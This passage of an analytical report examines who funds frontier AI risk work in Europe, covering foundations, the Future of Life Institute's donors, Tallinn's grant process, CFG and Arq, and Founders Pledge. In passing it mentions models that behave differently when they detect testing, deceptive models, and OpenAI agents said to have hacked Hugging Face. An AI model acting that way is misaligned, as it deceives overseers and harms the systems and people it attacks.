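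A foundation with a fixed budget that gives €100,000 to KIRA has €100,000 less for groups such as AlgorithmWatch. The overall effect on the two fields depends on whether concern about catastrophe brings in new money or only moves existing money around. The European AI & Society Fund's annual income has more than tripled since 2020, while frontier-risk funding also grew rapidly. This is evidence against severe displacement of digital-rights funding, but ChatGPT may have increased both, and the Fund might have grown even faster without the competition. A better test would track the digital-rights budgets of foundations that start funding frontier-risk work and compare them with the budgets of similar foundations that don't, but Europe has almost none of the first group yet.

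The European AI & Society Fund has faced this argument itself. In its 2023 study, the Fund complained that some foundations saw AI-and-society work as a "zero-sum game" that took money from their existing priorities, and it wanted to change their minds. A frontier-risk fundraiser could make much the same case to the Fund's own partners.

### Who paid for the Future of Life Institute?

The Fund also feared that policymakers would mistake the position of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit, for the "civil society view". In March 2023 FLI published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Elon Musk signed it, as did more than 1,800 others within days. The Fund objected that FLI presented itself as a civil society organisation and took part in many of the same European policy forums as the Fund's grantees. It said that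 most of the letter's signatories already had a voice through industry or influential academics, and that Musk's foundation "largely funded" the institute.

FLI's accounts don't support this last claim. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* reproduces figures from the institute's American tax filings:

| Year | Gifts received | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2020 | $13.5m | $11.1m |
| 2021 | $670.5m | $16.1m |
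| 2022 | $0.02m | $379.0m |
| 2023 | $4.9m | $16.3m |
| 2024 | $21.1m | $17.4m |

Nearly all the money the Future of Life Institute (FLI) received in 2021 came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute* puts his gift at $665.8m. All other gifts up to the end of 2022 add up to about $18m, so even if Musk's foundation had given all of that, its share would have been under 3%. Buterin gave cryptocurrency, which was worth less by the time FLI had sold it. The tax filings and FLI's financial statement show losses of about $274m on its assets in 2021 and 2022. Even if all these losses are subtracted, the share from Musk's foundation could not have reached 5%.

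The claim may have been closer to the truth in the early years. The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Finances* credits Musk with the seed funding for its first grant programme, and the published figures for those years don't name donors. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* originally called Musk's foundation FLI's primary donor and later corrected this to "a major donor". FLI's president, Max Tegmark, told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter.

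Musk doesn't appear among the large donors of 2025 either. The Bundestag's lobby register entry for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) shows gifts of about €38.5m that year, almost all from the Lightcone Foundation. The entry doesn't identify the foundation's own donors, but the foundation may hold what remains of Buterin's gift. On its earlier *Finances* page, FLI reported only $85,000 from individual and new donors in 2024 and said the rest came from its endowment, yet its tax filing for that year shows $21.1m in gifts. Money from the endowment therefore seems to reach FLI as a gift from another body. FLI now refuses donations from AI companies, including Musk's SpaceXAI.

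The Fund named the wrong technology fortune, but its broader point still holds, because one very rich man, Buterin, paid for most of FLI's work. FLI replies that Buterin has no say in its decisions, but another donor, Jaan Tallinn, does have a say as a member of its five-person board.

Whether any rich donor should have this much influence is a question of values that no study can settle. It is awkward for traditional foundations too. Mercator is funded mainly by the Schmidt family's wealth and lobbies for competition policy that nobody elected it to pursue, although it does have committees and published rules. If the worry is that technology founders dominate frontier-risk work, a foundation with proper governance could dilute their influence by joining in, while staying out would leave them dominant. The Fund's claim that policymakers confuse FLI with civil society in general, however,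 can be tested easily. Researchers could ask officials and members of the European Parliament whom they think FLI represents and who pays for it.

### Do warnings of danger serve AI companies?

By 2026 the European AI & Society Fund had shifted its criticism from donors to companies. Its *Shaping the AI debate* begins with Musk, who became a trillionaire by selling investors a grand mission, and then turns to Anthropic. The Fund writes that Anthropic "supercharged its valuation while warning" that its Mythos model was dangerous enough to upend nations' economies and security. The word "while" suggests a connection, but the Fund does not claim that the warnings caused the rise.

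A connection is plausible, because a model that frightens governments must also be powerful, and investors pay for powerful models. But a company can lose foreign customers if its product looks dangerous, so it does not obviously gain from saying that it is. In June 2026, within days of Europe 2031's publication, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict its most advanced models for users outside the country. Negele told Jahangir he thought officials partly wanted to teach the company a lesson and partly worried that users could get round the models' safeguards.

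Anthropic's listing makes the claim about valuations easier to test. Economists could compare how its share price moves after product launches, revenue figures and warnings about danger. They would have to separate the effect of a warning from that of the new model it describes, since companies often announce both at once.

Even a clear rise in the share price wouldn't make the warnings false. Europe 2031 accepts that AI executives have conflicting interests but adds, "Just because AI companies say it's sunny doesn't mean it's dark outside." This objection is a reason not to trust companies and, if anything, supports funding outside evaluation. A foundation that suspects Anthropic of exaggerating has a good reason to pay someone independent to check, and the same tests would help to expose a false alarm or confirm a real one.

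The two fields also share more opponents than the Fund's tone suggests. The Fund names three beliefs that block legal protections for the public: that regulation stifles innovation, that AI is inevitable progress and that AI can "solve" national security. Belief in existential risk is not among them. PauseAI wants to halt the most powerful models, so it can hardly see progress as inevitable, and KIRA argued for binding duties on the makers of those models.

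### Is the evidence too speculative?

Critics of the FLI letter accused the institute of prioritizing imagined apocalyptic scenarios over racist or sexist bias in existing systems. A foundation board accustomed to court rulings and documented cases could reasonably share this criticism.

*Big bang, low bar* answers the *Nature* editorial with a basic rule of risk management: the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. A 1% chance of an event that kills a million people has the same expected death toll as the certain death of 10,000. The rule is sound, but applying it requires a probability, and nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe. In an older survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction at 5%, but this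 is expert opinion about something that has never happened. The rule also applies to pandemics, nuclear war and any other possible disaster, so it can give a board a reason to look into AI risk, but not a way to decide how much to spend.

Frederike Kaltheuner has a more precise objection to Europe 2031. In *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, she criticises its recommendations even assuming its premises are true, then turns to the premises. She told Jahangir that the scenario needs four conditions to hold at once: larger models must keep getting better, the best ones must keep a decisive lead, most of the economic value must arise at the frontier, and all of this must happen within a few years. If each condition had a 70% chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be 24%.

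This is a strong objection to a plan for European industry but a weaker one to frontier-risk work, which doesn't depend on all four assumptions. A terrorist could misuse a model whether or not its maker earned most of the industry's profits. And if the best models lost their lead because cheaper ones caught up, as Kaltheuner thinks possible, dangerous abilities would spread to more people.

Forecasts with dates can be partly checked. The scenario has Europe losing access to frontier models in 2029, and something similar happened in June 2026. Negele admits that it happened differently than in the scenario, and that many people in the field expected it at some point. One early success doesn't validate the other forecasts. The scenario also includes a ransomware wave in 2027 that starts with an openly available model as capable as Mythos, and by the end of that year anyone will be able to check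 whether it happened. A foundation that finds the evidence too thin could decide in advance which such events would change its mind.

### Competition policy and American money

Mercator and Bertelsmann could argue that they already reduce frontier risk by working on market power and accountability. Companies with less power would find it harder to resist regulators, and the officials who enforce the AI Act could demand safety tests as well as protection against discrimination. Von Thun's confidence in competition law fits this argument. A foundation that accepted it would not need a separate programme on frontier risk.

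The argument works better for accountability than for competition. A duty to report incidents or open a model to inspectors helps with both discrimination and loss of control. Breaking up a dominant company might help too, but it might also leave more developers racing one another with less money for testing. And no competition case will show whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Researchers could study the effect of competition by examining whether developers shorten their safety tests when a rival catches up and lengthen them after a regulator acts.

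Another possible reason for staying out is that American funders already pay for this work. None of these foundations is on record as giving that reason, but it would be easy to hold while American funding is growing so quickly. The argument is fairly convincing for technical research in California. It is less so for a group like Talos Network, which can't use its current donors' money for placements in government, or for policy work in Brussels, where an American donor may be a handicap. A European foundation's money adds little if American funders cut their own grants in response, but it does add something if they keep paying or if it funds work they had refused.

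### Did the incidents of 2026 move any foundation?

By the summer of 2026, foundations had events as well as forecasts to consider. Anthropic had warned about Mythos, the US government had cut off foreign users, and OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. No traditional European foundation is known to have started frontier-risk work in response.

Robert Bosch Stiftung had chosen AI as its theme by February, so the summer's events can't explain that decision. Mercator's August debate was a response to a piece of fiction, and its announcement doesn't mention the attack on Hugging Face. Jan Beckers committed his €50m in September, but his foundation was paying for frontier-risk work before 2026.

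The European AI & Society Fund had an opportunity to respond in July, when it opened *Building Narrative Power*, a €2m programme to help organisations tell new stories about AI. *Building Narrative Power* offers grants of up to €150,000 for work on data centres, jobs and young people's lives. The Fund's staff must have planned it well before the hack, so the themes are weak evidence of how they saw the hack. It is more revealing that they picked these subjects because research suggested that the public cared about them most and was ready to mobilise.

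That is a sensible way to build a popular movement, but it works against frontier-risk proposals. Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophe, even after reading headlines about extinction. If the Fund keeps choosing themes by public concern, an incident would have to change public opinion before it could affect the Fund's grants. AI Now and KIRA could both campaign on data centres, but a proposal on deceptive models would fit none of the three themes.

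It is also too early to expect much. The Fund will decide on these grants on 14 December 2026, and the projects start in February 2027. A foundation that began to discuss frontier risk after the July attack might need a year or more to approve a grant. Mercator's full 2026 project list could include a small first grant, and its 2027 list will be a fairer test.

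## Which European founders and wealthy families fund frontier-risk work?

Jan Beckers and a few other rich Europeans, most of whom made their money in technology, were funding frontier-risk work before the incidents of 2026. The best known of them, Jaan Tallinn, gave $51m in 2024, equal to about four-fifths of what Stiftung Mercator approved for all its projects that year. But little of this money goes to continental Europe. Tallinn's main grant round and Macroscopic, the Swiss non-profit, together supplied about $65m in 2025, or roughly 11% of Manifund's worldwide total. Only about $2m of Tallinn's share was for groups on the continent, and Macroscopic's best-known grantees are all in Britain or the United States.

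### Steven Schuurman and the Centre for Future Generations

Steven Schuurman, a Dutch entrepreneur who co-founded the search-software company Elastic, also co-founded the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) in Brussels and chairs its board. CFG's *Funding principles* lists his Dreamery Foundation and the Tanka Foundation as its two sources of seed money, which covers its baseline costs for the first five years. The Powoki Foundation also helps with general running costs. The list doesn't include the amounts given or the sources of Tanka's and Powoki's money.

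A promise to cover basic costs for five years is generous by the standards of this field. SaferAI and CeSIA received money from Tallinn in some years but not others, while CFG could hire people knowing that its basic costs were covered. CFG doesn't specify when the five years began, but an early governance plan covered 2021 to 2025. If the two periods match, the promise has already expired.

CFG lists seven other donors, which fund particular programmes. At least four are American, including the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and DAFgiving360, which both manage charitable accounts for individual givers. The list also includes the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and ARIA, a British government research agency. The DAFgiving360 gift comes from a climate fund, so some of this money is probably unrelated to AI.

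One small programme grant shows why the seed money mattered. ACX Grants, a scheme run by the American blogger Scott Alexander, gave CFG $30,000 for its scenarios of how AI might develop. According to CFG's final report on Manifund, from July 2026, about €25,000 paid for 85% of one analyst's salary costs from January to April, and €21 went on a working lunch with policymakers. The team tested more than forty policy options against five scenarios, which ranged from slower progress to an explosive rise in AI's abilities, and published the twenty that did well in all five. CFG's core funds covered an overspend of €18.39. They presumably also paid for the office and the managers, without which a grant of this size would have achieved much less.

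Spending at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) has grown faster than its income. The 2023 figures below come from a Dutch public filing (Centre for Future Generations, 2024), and the later ones come from CFG's filing for 2025, *Standard form publication requirement Fundraising institutions (ANBI)*.

| Year | Income | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | €2.66m | €1.96m | €0.70m surplus |
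| 2024 | €3.73m | €4.80m | €1.07m deficit |
| 2025 | €5.42m | €7.12m | €1.71m deficit |

CFG's reserve fell from about €2.8m to €465,000 during 2025, enough for a little over three weeks of spending at that year's rate. This doesn't prove that the organisation is in trouble, because its backers may release money when it needs it. But the founder's promise has not produced an endowment. The accounts list €4.77m of the 2025 spending under "Gifts" without naming recipients. The Dutch foundation probably passes much of its money on, perhaps to its own operation in Brussels, so anyone adding up European spending on AI policy from such filings could easily count some of it twice.

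Schuurman's money has also gone to political causes, as CFG discloses. Dreamery has backed pro-climate and pro-European parties in the Netherlands, in Germany and at European level, along with youth-led campaign groups. CFG takes no money from political parties. Coefficient Giving argued that a policy group in Brussels gains standing from identifiably European funders, and Schuurman is one. But a Eurosceptic member of the European Parliament could dismiss a group funded by a donor to pro-European parties as easily as one funded by a Californian.

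### The move to Arq

Advanced AI was one of several subjects at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), alongside biotechnology, neurotechnology and climate interventions. By May 2026 CFG had moved its advanced-AI work into a new foundation, Arq, under Max Reddel. The board explains in *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home* that preparing for AGI, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, had gone from a niche concern to a mainstream priority in the European institutions. The only other reason it gives is that such a fast-moving field deserved its own institution. Arq would continue the team's work and extend it to how ready institutions and society are for the most advanced systems. CFG would keep AI as one of several technologies it studies.

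The announcement is undated, but the split probably happened in the first months of 2026. In December 2025, *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) called for a European preparedness plan and still listed CFG as the employer of four of its eleven authors, including Reddel. In May 2026, *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* advertised two Arq jobs in Brussels.

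Arq is financially independent of CFG, and the announcement names none of its donors, so it is unclear whether Schuurman still funds the work he helped to start. Arq must have a fair amount of funding, because the job board described it as fast-growing, one post offered €40,000 to €60,000, and it covered some of the costs of Europe 2031. If its backers are mainly European, it may be the best-funded example of European donors supporting European policy work on frontier AI. The team has become more dependent on American money than it was at CFG if most of the backers are American. Arq could clarify this by publishing a donor list like CFG's.

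Arq also fits the definition of frontier-risk work better than CFG did, though not perfectly. Europe 2031's *About* (2026) describes Arq as a think tank that prepares Europe for transformative AI, and that work covers jobs and economic power as well as catastrophe.

### How Jaan Tallinn divides his money

Tallinn leaves much of the choice of grants to evaluators, using a method described in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Twelve evaluators took part that year, six in a main group and three each in groups focused on fairness and on freedom. For each application, an evaluator estimates how much good an extra dollar would do at each level of funding. She might consider a laboratory's first $100,000 very valuable because it keeps two researchers employed, and the next $100,000 half as valuable.

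Tallinn makes similar estimates for the evaluators, which set how far he wants to defer to each. The software then simulates many ways of dividing the money. The evaluators discuss the applications and revise their numbers during the round, and Tallinn can make final adjustments before he settles the amounts.

The Fund recommended $34.3m in its 2025 round. When it announced the round, recipients had already received $6.2m, and another $18.5m was on its way. The remaining $9.7m was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money from someone else. Not all of the $34.3m is for AI; SecureDNA, for example, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, was to get $1.5m.

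Eight of the projects would receive their money through charities in continental Europe, about $2.0m in total, or 6% of the round. The largest sums were $706,000 for the ACS group in Prague, $400,000 for the Simon Institute, $311,000 for SaferAI and $251,000 for OAISIS, which supports whistleblowers at AI companies. These figures include matching pledges, so SaferAI's one-year total is higher than the $295,000 in outright grants it received over two years. Adding The Future Society, an American charity that also works on EU policy, would raise the continental share to about 7%.

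About $560,000 of the continental money depended on matching gifts. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) describes the pledges as an experiment to help applicants raise money more widely, because the Fund's money was "getting ridiculously contested". The Fund matches outside gifts at rates such as half, equal or triple the amount. At an equal rate, a €50,000 gift to SaferAI would have brought in another €50,000 from Tallinn, so a European foundation trying out the subject with a small first grant could have doubled the grant's effect.

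Under a five-year pledge from 2020, Tallinn's minimum yearly giving depended on the price of the cryptocurrency ether. For 2024 he committed the value of 20,000 ether at the year's lowest price, $2,100, which came to $42m, and he gave $51m. The pledge ended that year, so his grantees can no longer use its formula to work out the least he will give. He wrote that his philanthropy would continue, and he promised at least $10m for the 2025 round, which grew to more than three times that sum.

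### Swiss and German donors

Macroscopic gives away nearly as much as Tallinn does through his annual round. The Basel non-profit began in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research and was later called Polaris Ventures. The EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* put its assets at around $200m in July 2022. In 2021 Macroscopic promised $15m to the Cooperative AI Foundation, a British charity, and $3m to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh for a laboratory on cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can reach agreements and avoid destructive conflict.

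The EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* puts the funder's grants at about $30m in 2025. Besides conflict, Macroscopic is concerned with the welfare of AI systems and with fanatical or malevolent people who might use AI to cause a catastrophe. Its upper limit of $100m a year covers investments as well as grants, according to Idealist's *Macroscopic Ventures*, so much of it might go to for-profit companies.

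The EA Forum lists four past Macroscopic grantees: a programme at New York University, the Center on Long-Term Risk in London, the Cooperative AI Foundation, and the Institute for Law and AI, which recruits in Washington and Cambridge. None is in continental Europe, though four examples can't show where all of Macroscopic's grants go. Macroscopic counts as a European funder because of its address, but neither the EA Forum nor Idealist identifies the people whose money it gives away, so that money may have come from outside Europe.

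Beckers's promise of €50m could make more difference to groups in Europe, because his foundation already supports one. Spread over three to seven years, it would come to between €7m and €17m a year. The lower figure of €7m is about 60 times what his Global Technology Risk (GTR) Foundation gave the KIRA Center in 2025. A third of that €7m, spent on the continent, would exceed the total recommended for continental projects in Tallinn's 2025 round. But the €50m is so far a commitment, and the payments on record are small.

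An individual donor of more modest means can also matter to a small group. Reinhard Wiesemann's gift to KIRA in 2025 was tiny by the standards of a large American funder, but it was about a fifth of what the group received in gifts that year.

| Donor | Source of wealth | Vehicle | Paid | Pledged or conditional | Known recipients on the continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | Skype and investments | Mainly the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $51m in 2024, worldwide | $9.7m of the 2025 round | ACS, Simon Institute, SaferAI and others |
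| Steven Schuurman | Elastic | Dreamery Foundation | Seed money, sum not published | None known | CFG |
| Unnamed donors | Not disclosed | Macroscopic | About $30m in 2025, worldwide | $18m promised in 2021, perhaps since paid | None known |
| Jan Beckers | Investing | GTR Foundation | €110,001–120,000 in 2025 | €50m over three to seven years | KIRA |
| Reinhard Wiesemann | Not disclosed | Direct gifts | €30,001–40,000 in 2025 | None known | KIRA |

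Old family fortunes are almost absent from the record. The nearest case is the Schmidts, whose money may have reached KIRA through Mercator's small gift. Families may well give more than the record shows, because an heir who gives through an adviser such as Founders Pledge or a pooled fund such as Astralis may never be named.

### Founders who fund other kinds of AI work

When Anthropic had to restrict its best models for foreign users in June 2026, a group of Dutch founders took it as a reason to build more AI in Europe. Lennard Zwart, Maarten Stolk and Philip Gast, who all come from AI businesses, were about to open The Stack, an Amsterdam hub for AI start-ups, with the accelerator Techleap. Its director, Esther Bisschop, called the news a "harsh wake-up call", according to IO+'s *New Amsterdam AI hub targets Europe sovereignty gap* (2026). The hub has raised more than €10m in private capital,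 over five times what Tallinn's 2025 round recommended for the continent. The money pays for offices, laboratories and events, and the three hope to house more than 200 other founders by 2029. The funding is meant to build an industry rather than serve as charity, and the plans include no work on catastrophic risk.

Clément Delangue, the French co-founder of Hugging Face, has publicly supported public-interest AI, a different cause from frontier risk. Fortune (2025) reported that he was one of ten technology entrepreneurs and investors who called for AI "public goods" in an open letter in February 2025. The letter came out just before the launch of a $400m foundation for public-interest AI, with France as its main government backer. Signing the letter did not involve giving money, and the foundation's main philanthropic funders were all American: the Omidyar Network's AI Collaborative and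 the MacArthur, McGovern and Ford foundations.

European AI companies also pledge resources, though these pledges are not evidence of how their founders use their own money. In October 2026 Mistral, the French model developer, joined Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation and several others in promising resources to RAISE, a European Commission scheme to give scientists better access to AI. Contributions can be models, computing power or data, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026).

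Hans-Werner Hector, the SAP co-founder who funded the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, has probably done more for safety than any other founder who funds AI but not risk work. Scientists at the institute could choose their subject, and one of them chose safety. A start-up hub is much less likely to lead to safety work, because its tenants have to find customers.

### One donor or a board

Mercator's staff can take six weeks to assess a one-page idea, and a successful application takes several months. Tallinn's system can pay some applicants before the evaluators finish. Seven of the eight continental projects in the 2025 round received these early "speculation grants", worth $250,000 in total. Tallinn can also change his budget during a round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend $10m to $20m but recommended $34.3m, while Mercator's yearly approvals stayed between €55m and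 about €61m from 2023 to 2025.

Giving money early can mean giving more than evaluators end up recommending. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute received an early grant of $235,000, but the evaluators later recommended $85,000. Across the whole round, the excess came to about $590,000, less than 2% of the total.

A founder can also act on a minority opinion, which is harder for a committee. The Fund's software averages the views of its twelve evaluators to create an extra, artificial one. This average recommended $3.58m of grants in 2025, none of it for the eight continental projects. All their money came from smaller groups of evaluators. The three people in the freedom group accounted for $689,000 of the $706,000 for ACS, and the Simon Institute's whole grant came from the main group. The average had limited money to allocate, so a zero means only that it ranked other applicants higher.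 Still, a system that required broad agreement might well have funded none of the continental projects, even though these evaluators already took AI risk seriously. A frontier-risk group that approaches a foundation board has to persuade people who mostly haven't thought about the subject.

Boards can take bold decisions too. Schuurman paid the basic costs of an organisation with no track record, and Mercator did something similar when its staff helped to found Agora Energiewende. But Grotewold had to win the foundation's support, while Schuurman could decide largely on his own.

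Personal networks matter most when there is no open application process, but they still matter a good deal when there is one, because evaluators who know the field well inevitably know many of the applicants. For example, two of Tallinn's main evaluators in 2025, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, which was recommended for $1.6m in that year's round. Only $46,000 of that came from their own group, so they don't seem to have steered the money to themselves.

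The European network is even smaller. Daan Juijn, now Arq's research director, wrote about AGI with Maksym Andriushchenko of the Tübingen institute and then co-wrote Europe 2031 with KIRA's Philip Fox. Europe 2031 invites people who have ideas but no money to get in touch, and offers to introduce them to interested philanthropists. This helps outsiders who read the invitation, but it also means that a few people in Brussels and Berlin can influence which European ideas donors hear about.

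The main weakness of relying on a founder is that one person can change his mind, lose his money or die. KIRA gets about two-thirds of its gifts from Beckers's foundation. Tallinn's formula would have halved his 2024 commitment if the lowest price of ether had been half as high. Mercator also depends mostly on one family, the Schmidts, but it has survived changes of leadership and makes four-year grants. An organisation would do best to start with a founder's money and continue with a foundation's, but so far none of the ten frontier-risk groups with known donors has managed to get much of both.

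### Donors who own shares in AI companies

Macroscopic invested in Anthropic's Series A and Series B, so a non-profit that funds work to restrain dangerous uses of AI has also owned part of a company that builds it. At Anthropic's listing price of $1.5 trillion, an early stake would be worth many times what it cost, though neither the size of Macroscopic's investment nor how much of it remains is public. Any profit belongs to the non-profit rather than to a private person, which removes the most direct conflict of interest, but Macroscopic still has more money to give away when Anthropic does well.

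Macroscopic might come to prefer policies that suit Anthropic, which is a greater danger than that it would suppress bad news about the company. Macroscopic supports work on compute governance, meaning rules about who may use very large amounts of computing power. Such rules could reduce the risk of misuse, but they could also burden Anthropic's smaller rivals. There is no evidence that Macroscopic has chosen grants to burden those rivals, but an outsider would find it hard to tell that motive from a wish to reduce misuse.

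Tallinn has a similar conflict. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that compiles information from other sources, lists a stake in Anthropic among his holdings and reports that he has invested in more than 100 start-ups. It estimates his fortune at anywhere from $3bn to more than $10bn, a range too wide to show how much of it depends on AI.

His grants give some idea of whether this influences him. In 2026 he gave about $1m to PauseAI, and his 2025 grant round supported MIRI, which has long warned against building the most powerful models, and OAISIS, the whistleblower group. A donor who cared mainly about his Anthropic shares would be unlikely to fund these groups. But $1m is a tiny part of his fortune, and the grant list omits the applicants he turned down.

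Recipients' own rules don't deal with this problem well. The Future of Life Institute refuses donations from AI companies but has Tallinn on its board. Astralis turns away the major AI companies and their employees, and CFG won't accept primary funding from any corporation. As stated, none of these rules covers an outside investor whose wealth rises with Anthropic's share price.

Tallinn also gives to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, alongside Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and three American foundations. The fund pays for independent research and outside testing of frontier models. The Meridian Institute, an outside body, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The philanthropists' money makes the fund less dependent on the industry, but the Forum, an industry association founded by those four companies, has managed it directly since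 Meridian's announcement.

Europe 2031 has had to answer a related question about its authors, who include Judith Dada, a partner in a venture capital fund, and Michiel Bakker, who works at Google DeepMind. The group replies that everyone took part in a personal capacity, that it wanted a mix of backgrounds, and that it has no profit motive and took no money from the AI industry. This explains who paid for the scenario better than it explains who would gain from it. A large public effort to build European computing power could raise the value of the companies that Dada's fund invests in, whatever she intended.

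Donors could reduce such doubts by publishing their AI holdings and letting someone who has none decide on grants that affect those companies. They could also share the funding with a foundation that owns no AI shares. Such a partner would be useful for tests of Anthropic's models, even if Tallinn or Macroscopic could easily pay for them alone.

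## How do donation advisers and small donors in Europe contribute?

Small donors in Europe, who rarely have evaluators to help them choose grants, can give through a donation adviser or directly to a small organisation. The continent's main donation platforms together raise about $40m a year, but probably only a small part of that goes to work on frontier AI risk. A direct appeal by a small organisation might raise enough to pay for one researcher.

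### From a pledge to a grant

Founders Pledge asks entrepreneurs and investors to promise part of their wealth to charity, often before they have it. It has over 2,300 members in more than 45 countries. Founders Pledge's *Our members* lists Anton Osika, who co-founded the AI coding company Lovable.

The pledge usually covers what a founder personally makes from selling her company or her shares, and she owes nothing if the company fails. Founders Pledge's *FAQ* gives a minimum of 5% and an average of over 10%. A founder who pledged 5% and made €10m would owe €500,000. She can also choose a higher rate above a threshold. If she pledged 10% of the first €5m and half of the rest, she would owe €3m on the same €10m.

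It is unclear how firmly a pledge binds a founder. An older profile of Founders Pledge on a charity jobs site said that it asked founders to "legally commit to giving", while the FAQ describes a "personal commitment" and sets no deadline for paying after a sale. Hoble tells founders in *The top five reasons why founders hesitate to pledge* that signing takes two minutes and that they don't have to give anything until they are ready. A charity therefore can't rely on a pledge to hire staff.

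Once she has the money, the founder can pay a charity directly or use a donor-advised fund, an account for charitable money from which she recommends grants over time. With a fund, she can give up the money years before any charity receives it. Founders Pledge runs such accounts, and the German version is free. Some British and American account holders can invest their balance while they decide where to give.

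She can then give to any non-profit in the world, including her own, but Founders Pledge recommends the funds and charities that its researchers rate most highly. It also discounts fees on gifts to them from its premium British and American accounts. According to Founders Pledge's *Impact Summary* (2026), members granted almost $298m to charities in 2025, including $196m to recommended ones. That is about two-thirds, compared with less than a third over the organisation's whole history, so its advice seems to have become more influential.

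A founder worried about AI would probably choose the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which also covers nuclear war and pandemics. Ordinary donors can contribute too, and the German-language giving platform bcause has offered them the fund on its page *Founders Pledge*. The fund's researchers look for underfunded work, assess the organisations and decide on grants. In May 2025 the fund gave $400,000 for research on how to end a nuclear war, so someone who cares only about AI might do better to choose a recipient themselves.

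Founders Pledge reports to its donors, which is easier for some causes than others. It projects that its 2025 grants will protect 29.8 million children from parasitic worms. For AI and biosecurity, it reports only that its money built capacity through the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

### Grants for the EU AI Office

In the first half of 2026 Founders Pledge made five frontier-AI grants worth about $1.16m:

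| Recipient | Sum | Work |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $500,000 | Manipulation tests for the EU AI Office |
| Future Matters | $301,600 | Coordination among about 130 organisations |
| Apart Research | $200,000 | Six-month task force on manipulation for the EU AI Office |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $100,000 | Polling and press work in Britain |
| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | Public dashboard of AI test results |

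Three-fifths of the money pays for tests to help the EU AI Office enforce the AI Act. Founders Pledge argued that the Office had the legal authority to act but lacked the capacity, and that the non-profits helping it needed money before its new powers took effect. Apart's team was to produce the measurements the Office needed by then. A foundation that takes several months to approve a proposal could easily have missed the deadline.

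The smallest grant pays for a dashboard where policymakers can read and compare the results of AI model tests. The same model can get different scores on the same test, and officials can't compare the results because nobody has recorded the testing conditions. The EvalEval Coalition, which has 400 members, has developed a standard format for recording them, and the American government's testing centre has adopted it.

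Members and other supporters of Founders Pledge gave $200,000 of the $1.16m, half for FAR.AI and half apparently for Apart. The rest seems to have come from the fund. Giving at this rate would total about $2.3m over a full year, or just over 1% of what Founders Pledge directed to its recommendations in 2025. Its largest recommended grant that year, $23m to the American organisation DEPLOY/US, was about 20 times the five grants combined. Members may also support frontier-risk groups directly, but AI is clearly a small part of what Founders Pledge recommends.

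The Impact Summary doesn't break down members or money by country, so the European share of these grants is unknown. Founders Pledge has wealthy European members, including Osika and Taavet Hinrikus, the Estonian co-founder of Wise, but the money for a grant from its fund to Berlin could come mostly from American or British members.

### Effektiv Spenden and its counterparts

Donors who have no company to sell can use a national donation platform. A donor picks a charity or a fund and pays the platform, which passes the money on. The platforms generally rely on research by specialist evaluators. Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, reports how much the main ones moved in 2025 to charities that such evaluators support:

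| Platform | Where it raises money | Money moved in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effektiv Spenden | Germany, Austria and Switzerland | About $35m |
| Doneer Effectief | Netherlands | Over $5m |
| Gi Effektivt | Norway | Over $1m |
| Ge Effektivt | Sweden | Over $1m |
| Ayuda Efectiva | Spain | Over $1m |

Moore works for Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give away 10% of their income and supports these platforms. His figures come largely from what the organisations told him and are heavily rounded. Elsewhere in the memo, he puts Effektiv Spenden's total at about $30m. Even the lower figure is nearly half of the $64m that national platforms worldwide raised in 2025.

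Moore doesn't say what share of any platform's donations went to AI, or which AI organisations the donors supported. He estimates that about 20% of the money from the wider network of advisers and funds went to reducing global catastrophic risks in 2025, down from 30% in 2024. These figures exclude the network's two largest members, Coefficient Giving and the American charity evaluator GiveWell. If Effektiv Spenden's donors matched the 20% average, they gave about $7m to reducing all such risks, including pandemics and nuclear war.

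The true figure is probably lower, because the average includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, which each moved about $30m and concentrate on catastrophic risks. Without them, the share falls to roughly 9%. That would be about $3m for Effektiv Spenden, with only part of it for AI. This is a guess based on rounded numbers. Effektiv Spenden could replace it with an actual figure by publishing its donations to AI organisations each year.

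How these platforms attract donors may help explain a low share. The Belgian platform Effectief Geven's *Jaarverslag 2024*, its annual report, claims that €100 given to an exceptionally effective charity can achieve as much as €10,000 given to an average one. This is a persuasive argument for buying malaria nets, because researchers can count the deaths they prevent, but nobody can make a comparable calculation for a study of deceptive AI models. Donors drawn to these platforms by measurable results may reasonably prefer to fund nets.

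Many donors also come to these platforms with no interest in AI risk. In the comments on *Effektiv Spenden review of the year 2021*, someone from Ayuda Efectiva wrote that its donors were even less likely than Effektiv Spenden's to have known about effective altruism beforehand. The platforms are valuable to a frontier-risk fundraiser because they reach people outside the usual networks, but the fundraiser has to start by explaining the subject.

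### Money crosses the Atlantic in both directions

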